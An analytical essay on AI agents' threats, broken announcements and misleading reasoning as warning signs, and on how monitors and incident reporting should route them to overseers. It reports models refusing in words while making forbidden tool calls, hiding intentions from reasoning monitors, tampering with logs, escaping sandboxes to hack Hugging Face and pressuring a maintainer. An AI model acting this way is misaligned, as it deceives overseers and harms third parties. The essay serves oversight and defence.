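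Some promises fail because the agent can't keep them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) applies an old idea from the philosophy of language, that a promise is defective if the speaker can't do what they promise. For example, an agent that promises to remember something for next week has to write it to storage. If it hasn't, an operator can tell that the promise is empty without knowing the agent's intentions.

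These results mostly concern statements that make the model look good. An admission that it would do harm goes against the bias that Blandfort and Pawar found, so it might plausibly be more informative than a denial. Their experiments did not test this separately.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model's statement and action sometimes contradict each other within the same task. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated jobs in fields such as medicine, finance and law, with working imitations of the tools for those jobs. They then asked the models to do forbidden things, such as retrieving confidential patient records. In one version of the test, the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised. Even then, the researchers found 219 cases in which a model refused in its reply but had made a forbidden tool call.

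The share of verbal refusals that came with a forbidden call depended heavily on the model and the instructions. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 cases where it refused in words (79%), compared with 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With the cautious instructions, the rate ranged from 1% for Claude to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Some of these contradictions may be late changes of course. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the final reply, which comes after all the tool calls, so a model might have fetched the records and then declined to share them because of what they contained. Someone who read only the refusal would still wrongly conclude that the model had never fetched the records.

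In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied five smaller open-weight models. They presented each harmful request once as an ordinary chat and once with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of the requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call in the second version. The wording may explain part of this gap, since the second version named specific tools. The lowest figure makes Cohere's Command R7B look safer than it is, because the model made tool calls for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

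One likely reason for the gap is that developers have mostly taught models to refuse in text, the same weakness that Anthropic found in Claude 4. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) tested whether more training of this kind would also affect tool calls. Fine-tuning on 80 harmful requests with written refusals, together with 80 harmless ones, carried over to tool use in a few cases. In others it damaged the model, and two models stopped using the tool even for harmless requests.

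These studies suggest that threat-free replies give operators only limited evidence that an agent is behaving well, since it can behave badly while giving exactly the replies its developer would want.

### Announcements in games

Games let researchers compare announcements with actions more cleanly, because the rules define every possible move. In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move to the others and then chose its actual move, which could differ from the one it announced.

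When all five agents ran on the same model, they broke between 0% and 98.6% of their announcements, depending on the model and the game. No model was consistently honest. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its announcements in one game and 62% of them in another. An operator who had seen only the first game would have trusted it far too much in the second.

A model that breaks its announcement does not always behave worse than it said it would. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each has a reason to order the expensive meal even though everyone does better if they all order the cheap one. Llama 4 Maverick broke its announcements 98% of the time, mostly by announcing the expensive meal and ordering the cheap one. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements almost as often but ended up ordering the expensive meal. Anyone who knew to expect the opposite of what Llama announced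 could have predicted its orders very well, but that knowledge would not have helped much in a different game, where Llama behaved differently.

An earlier experiment, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), also found models breaking public promises for gain. The researchers assigned the promises to the models, so the experiment is weaker evidence about statements a model makes on its own initiative.

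Threats play a larger part in the war games in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Three models led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On every turn, each side publicly signalled an action and privately chose one, which could differ from the signal. The chosen action matched the signal about 70% of the time overall, but only 50% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Claude Sonnet 4 made both kinds of error. It threatened all-out nuclear strikes in 64% of its games and never carried one out, so these threats were false alarms. But 70% of its mid-level actions were more aggressive than it had announced. Anyone who concluded from the nuclear threats that Claude was bluffing would have been unprepared for these actions. A war game rewards bluffing, and Payne's models were playing leaders who might well bluff. A coding agent that threatens its operator isn't in a war game, but its threat may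 be role-play too.

### What the chain of thought reveals

In some of these experiments, private plans predicted the agent's actions better than public announcements did. In the games where Shi and colleagues saw the most broken announcements, the agent had stated in its private plan that it would announce one move and play another in more than 90% of the cases where it broke its announcement. In another game, however, GPT-5.2's plans predicted only 4.5% of its broken announcements. In the rest, it apparently switched moves at the last moment.

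These percentages are detection rates, meaning the share of misbehaviour that a plan preceded, not the chance that an agent with a bad plan carries it out. Shi and colleagues have a separate category for agents that planned to deceive the others and then kept their word, which is almost exactly what happened in Event B. Estimating how worrying Event B is would also require the size of that category.

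Ordinary agents don't always write down a plan, and what they write may leave out what matters. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with a hint about the answer. When the models used the hint, the share of cases in which their reasoning mentioned it was often below 20%. As *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) notes, the models also tended not to mention exploiting flaws in how a task was scored, even though nobody had trained them to satisfy a monitor. Using a hint is hardly misconduct, so the 20% figure may not carry over to more serious behaviour, but the findings are a strong reason not to treat reasoning that shows no problem as proof that nothing was wrong.

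*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that a model's written reasoning can omit key influences even on hard problems, where the model has to reason in writing to reach the answer. The model may need the text for one part of the problem while something it never mentions decides the rest.

A model can also state a good intention in its reasoning and then not follow it. Cartagena and Teixeira examined 254 runs in which Claude made a forbidden call, and a keyword search suggested that Claude had recognised the danger in its reasoning in 222 of them. In one of these, Claude wrote that it should not help bypass security, then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if necessary. The controls did stop it, but a monitor looking only for stated bad intentions could have missed the attempt.

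Reasoning text can still be useful. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which correctly explains how the model reached its answer, from monitorable reasoning, which a reader can use to detect something about the model's behaviour. Reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. For example, if agents that write about hiding a failed test hide failures more often than other agents do, the text is a useful warning even if it omits the real cause of the behaviour.

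### When real misbehaviour is rare

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare enough. Suppose a monitor flags events that look like the start of serious misconduct. The share of flagged events that are real is:

**share real = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b))**

Here b is the base rate, the proportion of events that are real misconduct. The detection rate, s, is the proportion of misconduct events that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the proportion of innocent events that it flags.

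For example, if the base rate is 1 in 10,000 and the detection rate is 80%, a million events include 100 real ones, and the monitor catches 80 of them.

| False-alarm rate | Real events flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | About 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 0.01% | 80 | About 100 | 44% |

If almost all events are innocent, a monitor that correctly clears 99% of them can still be wrong in more than 99% of its flags. These inputs are illustrative, and the base rate is the hardest of them to know.

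Some developers have published error rates for monitors that judge agents' actions rather than their threats. In auto mode, a setting in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, classifiers decide whether the agent's actions can go ahead without a person's approval. According to Anthropic's figures, which the blog gu-log (2026) repeats, the system wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

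With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, those figures mean that every million calls would produce 83 correct flags and about 4,000 false alarms, so about 2% of flags would be correct. The 17% miss rate is based on only nine missed cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. This uncertainty barely changes the share of flags that are correct. In a later controlled study that Willison discusses, auto mode missed 11% of dangerous actions. Using that figure raises the share only to about 2.2%, whereas halving the false alarms would nearly double it.

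Anthropic's system has two stages. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the real cases, but it also flagged 8.5% of ordinary calls, so at the same base rate only about one flag in a thousand would be real. Adding the second stage removes most of these false alarms, but the system then misses more real events.

A flag can be strong evidence of misconduct even if it is 98% likely to be wrong. In this example, a flag raises the chance of misconduct two-hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 50. At least half the flags would be correct only if about one call in 200 or more involved misconduct.

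Serious cases appear to be rare in OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that the company monitored tens of millions of sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking the agents. None triggered the highest-level alert, which is meant for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

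These figures also limit the false-alarm rate, since there can't be more false alarms than alerts. If there were 20 million sessions, the rate for moderate alerts was at most 0.005%, far below the rate for auto mode. The two systems judge different things, so the lower rate doesn't mean OpenAI's monitor is better. It also doesn't show what the monitor missed. The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, which is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice.

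Applying the formula to threats requires knowing how often agents that go on to do harm threaten it first, and how often harmless agents make the same threat. The blackmail tests and war games suggest that harmless threats may be common in artificial settings. Threats appear to be rare in ordinary use, but a rare threat could be either strong evidence of harm to come or meaningless output.

### Making a threat and posing one

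Researchers who study human violence have long distinguished making a threat from posing one, since many people who make threats never pose a danger. Some of the most dangerous people also make no threats. In a US Secret Service study in the 1990s, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked prominent Americans or come close to doing so. Fewer than a tenth had directly threatened the target or told the police.

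Attackers often tell someone other than the target. A later study by the Secret Service and the US Department of Education covered 37 attacks at schools. In about four-fifths of them, at least one other person knew beforehand that the attacker was considering or planning something, although most attackers had not threatened their targets directly. Reading a model's chain of thought is a little like hearing from that other person, and it may be more informative than an open threat because it, too, is not intended for the target.

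Threats can still be a sign of danger. Lisa Warren and colleagues followed 613 people in Australia who had been convicted of threatening to kill someone. Within ten years, courts had convicted 44% of them of further violence, but only 3% of homicide. The threats were a much better sign of violence in general than of killing. Everyone in the sample had made a threat serious enough to end in a conviction, so the figures for threats in general are probably lower.

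The comparison between human threats and those of AI agents fails in several ways. People who assess human threats look for preparation, such as buying a weapon or visiting the site, which may take weeks. An agent that already has the necessary password can go from planning a deletion to carrying it out in seconds. A person who makes a threat also risks being arrested and losing friends, so the threat is some evidence of how much they care. As far as anyone knows, an agent risks nothing comparable, and it may be continuing a story that its prompt suggested.

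A human threat also comes from one person with one history, whereas thousands of copies of a model can run at once under different instructions. A threat from one copy might be caused by a fault that all the copies share, or only by an unusual prompt.

But copies also allow an experiment that would be impossible with people. Researchers could simulate Event A a thousand times, letting the operator go ahead with the replacement each time, and compare how often the agent deletes the backups when it has made a threat and when it hasn't. The agent might recognise the simulation, as Claude Opus 4 sometimes did, but the result would still be a better starting point than the 2% invented for the risk formula.

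## How should warning statements reach the people who oversee agents?

An operator who receives a threat today has to respond without knowing how often agents carry out their threats. A good response depends on deciding beforehand who reviews a warning, what they may do about it, and when they must escalate it to someone with more authority or a wider view. These decisions mattered at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, when its agents broke into another company's systems weeks after staff had seen signs of trouble.

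### From detection to decision

A warning can get lost at any of six steps.

| Step | Who decides | What can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Record the statement and the log around it | Whoever configures the logging, in advance | The log leaves out tool calls, or nobody reads it |
| Check that it is authentic | The first reviewer | Someone faked a screenshot or asked for the threat |
| Assess what the agent can do | Whoever runs the systems it can reach | The documented permissions are wrong |
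| Take an immediate step | The responder on call | The responder waits for proof or lacks authority |
| Group it with similar events | An analyst who sees reports from many teams | Each team closes its own small event |
| Pass it on or close it | The person accountable for the agent | The warning reaches someone who can't act on it |

It is hard to tell what led to a threat from the threat alone. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that reports include the agent's activity log, documentation of the system and details of the tools it used. The log should also cover what the agent did after the threat, because those actions are some of the best evidence of how serious it was.

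Agents may interfere with this record. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the OpenAI agents tried to tamper with logs so that an automatic scorer would accept their cheating. OpenAI found that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read, which is a good reason to keep logs where agents can't write to them. Someone also has to search the logs. Anthropic didn't find one case from January until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

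An operator who has the original log can check authenticity most easily. For outsiders, Shaffer Shane and colleagues recommend prioritising shared chat links over screenshots, because users can doctor a screenshot but not a shared link. An authentic threat may still be role-play that the user requested earlier in the conversation, so the reviewer should read from the beginning. Reasoning text needs extra care, since some products display only a summary written by a second model. In one screenshot that the observatory collected but nobody could verify, Claude's summariser appeared to refuse to rewrite reasoning that contained hidden, encoded text.

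The reviewer doesn't need to establish what the agent intended. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their escalation criteria because people can rarely determine it at this stage, and they note that international health rules likewise apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. It is more useful to find out what the agent can reach, preferably by testing its access. In evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner, Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but the machines did have access and neither company knew. A reviewer who trusted those instructions would have rated a threat from that agent far too low.

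The responder can immediately pause the agent, reduce its permissions or require human approval for each action. In Event A, removing the agent's write access to the backups is better than rushing to replace it, because it threatened to act if replaced. The responder needs the authority to take such steps without first persuading the team that depends on the agent.

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that settles many such arguments in advance. Its most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and the company expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule will interrupt some harmless work, but that work can usually resume, and a pause may prevent a permanent loss such as a deleted backup.

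### What people saw before the break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to test how well its models could hack. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments meant to keep them off the internet, but they could still reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied software packages. They used it to exchange messages, then to get online, and eventually to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

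OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following sequence.

| Date | What happened or came to light | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file | None described |
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and disallowed internet access | None described |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an evaluation that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
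| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of Artifactory | They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | OpenAI did not yet know |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led investigators to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the evaluation |

The agents' statements gave a warning, although none was a threat. The note of 12 May read like a polite request: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" It mattered because agents on separate tasks were not supposed to communicate. Under the working rule, such a note is also more than a statement, because the programs that read it could act on it.

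The responders knew about the message board by 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, but the information had not reached the people with the widest view. OpenAI acknowledges that in early July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

OpenAI also calculates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, because the models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the automatic graders. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the incident, which biases the comparison in its favor. The alert of 27 June also came much earlier than this one would have, so a different decision that day would have helped more than a better monitor.

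That decision is easier to criticise in hindsight than it was to get right at the time, because agents in a hacking test are supposed to probe systems and a network scan would not have looked very strange. The stronger sign was that the agents were working together through a service meant for something else. A rule written in advance could have made that a reason to stop. OpenAI is now developing escalation triggers that include unauthorised coordination between agents.

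Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a clearer verbal warning. During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 prepared to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Early in the run, the model wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be an actual attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the registry was simulated, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged. The package ran on 15 real systems.

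Nobody was reading those logs in real time. If a monitor had paused the run at that point, a person could have checked whether the machine was online and settled that question without a theory about Claude's motives.

In one of the other two incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real company, but never stopped for that reason. In the other, a newer research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. A statement that the target may be real therefore didn't reliably predict what the model would do next, but it was still a very good reason to alert a person. It is unknown how often this trigger would raise false alarms, because Anthropic found these cases by looking for internet access and did not report how many harmless runs contained similar reasoning.

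### Deciding in advance what to watch for

The Institute for Security and Technology's method, indications and warning, comes from Cold War intelligence work. Analysts listed in advance the signs of preparation for an attack, such as troop movements or equipment build-ups, and then watched for them. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply this to AI by separating indicators from indications. An indicator is a type of behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, such as deception. An indication is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred, and it can trigger a pre-scripted response.

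The method suits threats and plans because a statement can be an indication before anyone is harmed. Operators would need the scripts most, but Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave practical mitigation strategies to later publications. If OpenAI had treated messages between separate agents as an indicator, with a pause as the scripted response, the on-call staff would have had much less to decide on 27 June.

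In August, the Institute for Security and Technology applied the method to the summer's events in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The paper covers the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins and a third case, from the UK AI Security Institute's own hacking tests. The British testers recorded 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by a Claude Mythos 5 agent and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious one, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer recognized the attempt and refused.

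The institute places all three sets of events at level 2 on its scale of lost control, because they affected real systems and involved unauthorised resource acquisition, one of its seven indicators. That rating looks low for the British case, where the institute also finds deception and manipulation, because its scale lists a case with three indicators under level 4. If the institute can apply its own scale this loosely, an operator shouldn't rely on the level to decide whom to call.

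Its list of shared conditions is more useful because operators can check for them before an agent writes anything alarming. In every case, the testers had switched off some safety classifiers, nobody was monitoring in real time, and there was a route to the internet.

### Which warnings should travel further?

Gomez and colleagues designed their framework to decide which AI events need international attention. It classifies an event as "escalate" if it requires coordination between countries, "alert" if it calls only for shared information or practical help, and "discard" if it needs no international response. A company may still need to do a lot about a discarded event.

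| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help to cause the event? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exclusion apply, for example for military systems? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the event share a root cause with other recent events? |
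| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and was it at least severe (level 4 of 5)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrowly averted event expose a weakness that other systems or countries share? |

The third criterion applies before any harm occurs. It is modeled on the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report even one case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues justify such triggers where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no one can see both the dangerous event and its results. A chatbot's answer could meet the criterion by giving someone real help with a biological weapon. Most threats could not meet it, because an agent's announcement that it will delete some backups falls far short of escaping its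 developer's control.

The fourth criterion lets assessors combine events that share a cause when each would be too small on its own. The cause can be technical, such as a software fault, or it can be a model's capabilities or the context in which people use it. The precedent is an EU rule that requires financial firms to add together computer failures with the same root cause. If ten companies each find that an agent forged one approval, each may reasonably call it a minor bug, but the developer that sees all ten cases would need to explain the pattern.

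Gomez and colleagues tested the framework on ten events. Five were escalated: a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude Code, sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, psychological harm to chatbot users, and two Russian influence operations. Two became alerts, and three were discarded.

Grouping decided the outcome for the deepfakes and the psychological harm. A single deepfake might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but Grok's users were making about 6,700 an hour at the peak. Gomez and colleagues write that the combined events passed the severity test, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored 3 in several categories, and the framework has no rule for adding those scores up, so the escalations seem to have depended on the assessors' judgement.

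An alert was issued under the near-miss criterion for Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers got into its exposed database in under three minutes and obtained about 1.5 million access tokens. This was a near miss because the researchers did little harm, but an attacker could have done a great deal.

The other alert concerned the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a blog post. Gomez and colleagues don't give their reasoning for this case, but their rules suggest it. The event didn't qualify for "escalate" because the post didn't involve a weapon or leaked weights, the assessors evidently did not treat it as a loss of developer control, and the harm to one man's reputation was well below severe. But other countries had reason to want the information, because the post exposed a weakness shared by other agents that can publish without approval, and nobody had identified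 the operator or the underlying model at the time of the assessment. An alert therefore seems right, since the event mattered mostly as a warning.

OpenAI allegedly did not tell the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The framework filters out this case because AI was a possible means of detection, not a cause. A framework that first screens incidents by whether AI caused them can therefore miss a failure to pass on a warning.

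### Routes for events that fall short of an incident

Companies need somewhere to send warnings that no law requires them to report. Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and healthcare. They found that one system rarely serves both learning and punishment, because people who fear a fine stop volunteering information. Near misses should therefore have a separate channel from legally required reports.

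The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator handed it to NASA, which has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports to punish anyone. The system has collected more than two million reports since 1975.

NASA runs a confidential reporting scheme for American railways, modelled on its aviation scheme, but it has been less successful. Only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join, because developers compete fiercely and already keep technical details secret. Aviation's other voluntary programmes also rely on labour unions, which barely exist in AI. Anonymity would be harder to protect in AI because there are so few frontier developers. A report about an unreleased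 model that threatened its engineers would practically identify the company.

Flaw reports are a better route when the problem is a repeatable weakness and nobody has been harmed. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for these reports, legal protection for researchers who report in good faith, and a way to pass a report to every developer whose models might share the flaw. A flaw report would suit the case of an agent that repeatedly plans to hide failed tests, if someone can reproduce the behaviour.

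But a flaw report can lead to a software fix without addressing the agent's behaviour. On 6 July OpenAI told JFrog, the company that makes Artifactory, about the vulnerability its agents had exploited. The report was quick and useful, but the hacking tests resumed the next day, and the agents soon found another way out. JFrog was the right company to tell about a software fault, but it could do nothing about models that kept looking for faults.

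Developers can act quickly on each other's disclosures. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. On 23 July, Anthropic halted its hacking tests and started searching its own evaluations. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed anything. If OpenAI had shared what its staff saw in late May, even privately, other developers could have started looking two months sooner.

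Such sharing still depends mostly on goodwill and publicity. OpenAI plans to set up clearer notification and escalation processes with the outside organisations that test its models. Shaffer Shane and colleagues would add monitoring of public posts, which doesn't need companies' cooperation. They want AI safety institutes and developers to fund it, and they want the search extended from X to sites such as Reddit and GitHub. They argue that an emergency response may need information within hours or minutes, much faster than most databases or reporting laws provide it. Researchers would still need to check public posts against developers' internal data.

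Someone also needs to investigate each report. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped examine the agents' behaviour in the Hugging Face case, but the Institute for Security and Technology notes that METR's review was brief and addressed specific questions. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into root causes. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates transport accidents but cannot regulate, and Wei and Heim think this makes companies more willing to take part.

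### Would more reporting backfire?

Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may stop reading carefully. Such alarms are hard to avoid because, when real problems are rare, even an accurate monitor can flag more harmless cases than real ones. OpenAI's 30-minute rule makes each false alarm more disruptive, because an unresolved alert stops somebody's work. The rule can work only if few alerts qualify, which is presumably why OpenAI sends round-the-clock pages only for the most severe ones.

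For the rest, Gomez and colleagues suggest borrowing from banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and investigate when losses exceed a set tolerance. They propose this for continuous harms such as chatbots' effects on mental health, but it would also suit empty threats. If a company's agents normally produce five a week and suddenly produce thirty, something has changed, perhaps a new model or a faulty prompt. Counting alone would miss a single threat from an agent whose permissions let it do real damage, so a person should see every threat from such an agent.

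Another objection is that publishing counts rewards companies for not looking for incidents. The organisations that Claude broke into hadn't detected the break-ins, so Anthropic could probably have avoided the bad publicity by never searching. Gomez and colleagues treat this weak incentive to search as an argument for mandatory reporting.

A mandate helps only if its terms are hard to evade. Wei and Heim cite American laws that excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, an exemption companies used even when the thief had also taken the key. "Alarming statement" would be a far vaguer term than "encrypted data". A sensible rule would require companies to report a short list of clearly defined events and let them report the rest confidentially. Publishing how many transcripts a company searched would also help, since four cases in 481 million is a far lower rate than four in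 a thousand.

The most troubling objection is that punishing models for what they disclose may teach them to stop disclosing it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating. When they also penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model learned to hide the intention and kept cheating. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which safety training sometimes made deceptive models better at concealing unsafe behaviour. That experiment is weaker evidence, because its researchers had deliberately built the deception into the models and were not penalising disclosed plans.

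This is a strong argument against training on the warnings, but not against acting on them. When an operator removes an agent's access to the backups, the model's weights stay the same. The danger arises later, if the developer collects the alarming transcripts and trains the next model not to write such things. OpenAI plans to monitor reasoning during training and to reward models for better behaviour. Those plans are compatible as long as the monitor's findings about the reasoning don't affect the reward. A developer who keeps the two separate has to tolerate a model that sometimes writes disturbing plans, and will find those plans hard to explain to customers who read them.

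### Events A, B and C

| Step | Event A: threat to delete backups | Event B: abandoned plan to hide a failed test | Event C: false claim to have saved files |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Record** | The threat, the agent's instructions and later access to the backups | The reasoning, the test output and the honest report | The claim, any attempt to save and the state of the folder |
| **Authenticate** | Check whether anyone requested role-play | Check whether the text is the original reasoning or a summary | Check the folder |
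| **Assess** | Test whether the agent can delete the backups and whether another copy exists | List the other tests it reports on | Find out whether it had a working save function |
| **Immediate step** | Remove write access, then decide about replacement | Have a person rerun some tests it reported as passed | Save the files properly |
| **Group** | Threats from the same model or under similar instructions | Other plans to mislead, whether or not the agent abandoned them | Other false confirmations from the same version |
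| **Pass on or close** | Tell the security lead and the developer | Send the developer a flaw report if the plan recurs; otherwise close | Tell the product team and close once it has fixed the fault |

Event A deserves the fastest response, and most of that response is easy. Changing a permission takes minutes and is worth doing even if the threat was meaningless. Under Gomez and colleagues' framework, the event would be an alert at most, and only if it exposed a weakness that other systems share.

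In Event B, the agent's honest report is a reason not to punish it, but the report doesn't show whether the agent hid failures in earlier tests. The operator can check by rerunning a sample of those tests. If the sample reveals no hidden failures, the operator can close the event and keep the record, so that reviewers will know about this plan if the agent abandons another.

A software fix would normally close Event C. If a second user receives the same false confirmation, that is a reason to reopen it, because a fault in every copy of the assistant will eventually affect someone who has already deleted the originals.
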